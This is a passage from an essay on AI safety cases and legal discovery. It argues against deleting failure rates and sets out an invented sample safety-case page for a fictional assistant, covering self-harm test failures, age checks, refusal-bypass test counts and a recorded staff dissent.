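Lawyers who advise a developer to cut a failure rate from its safety case would usually be giving bad advice. In discovery, the plaintiff will get the test results and the safety case, probably along with the draft that contained the number, and the edit will then look like concealment. BAE would have come out of the Nimrod inquiry much better if it had told its customer plainly how many hazards it had left open.

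Lawyers can still improve the document by correcting careless sentences, asking for the evidence behind claims, and keeping their legal advice in a separate memo, where it is more likely to stay confidential. A workable rule is that they may comment on anything but need the agreement of whoever wrote a hazard, number or dissent before deleting it, and the company keeps the earlier version.

The objection is stronger where nobody outside the company demands a proper safety case. If a danger has no known fix, and no regulator, insurer or large customer will ask about it, a lawyer who recommends writing less may well save the company money. Developers therefore need outside readers who can reject an empty document. METR's reviewers can tell the public that a report is inadequate, but they can't delay a release. British offshore regulators have more power, because an operator may not run an installation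 unless they have accepted its safety case.

### A page from Alder's safety case

Alder's safety lead might write the following page before releasing a new version of the assistant. The figures are invented, and the letters refer to Alder's six statements.

Alder assistant, version 4. Draft of 1 March 2027.

Claim: version 4 is safe enough for people aged 13 and over to use at home for writing, planning, pictures and conversation.

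Assumptions: about a million people use it each week, and the filters are always on.

| Use or misuse | Why it is listed | Claim | Evidence | Remaining risk and decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers use it as a therapist | Chief executive's interview (b) | It responds safely to signs of self-harm | System card (c): 10 failures in 500 short tests, or 2%. No long tests | Not supported. Perhaps 30 bad replies a week across all ages. Turn off open-ended chat for under-18s |
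| Users ask about drug doses | Complaints, although the terms (d) forbid medical use | It refuses dangerous requests and offers a helpline | 3 of the 10 failures involved medication | The terms don't prevent this. Fix the 3 failures and retest before release |
| Children lie about their age | Parents' complaints, although the terms (d) bar under-13s | Few succeed | None. Sign-up asks only for a date of birth | Not supported. Estimate the number by 1 April. No adverts in children's games |
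| Users try to get past refusals | The advert "never says no" (a) invites it | Refusals survive repeated attempts | Testers got past them in 6 of 50 attempts | Withdraw the advert today. Retest monthly |
| Someone seeks help with a weapon | Prospectus (e) | It gives no useful help | Outside chemists got none in 40 hours | Low, but 40 hours is a short test. Correct the prospectus if anyone succeeds |

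Dissent: on 20 February the test lead emailed, "The long self-harm tests aren't finished. Please delay the launch." (f)

The chief executive agreed to hold back open-ended chat for under-18s but not for adults, because version 3, which adults use now, fails 4% of the same tests. The test lead still disagrees about adults because nobody has tested either version in long conversations.

Reopen if: Alder changes an advert, the price or the minimum age, or a user comes to serious harm.

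Two of the five claims fail in this draft, so Alder can't yet make the overall claim for teenagers. A company that began by assuming the assistant was safe would have found a way to mark them as passed. The advert undermines the refusals that the rest of the case depends on, and the interview shows that the ban on medical use isn't followed in practice.

Suppose Alder releases version 4, and the 15-year-old gives a false date of birth, reaches the open-ended chat, asks about her medication and is badly hurt in May. Her lawyers would quote the third row to prove that Alder knew its age check was weak. Alder would reply that it had turned off the feature for her age group, withdrawn the advert and fixed the known failures on medication. The outcome would then depend largely on whether anyone had produced the estimate due on 1 April and how Alder responded to it.
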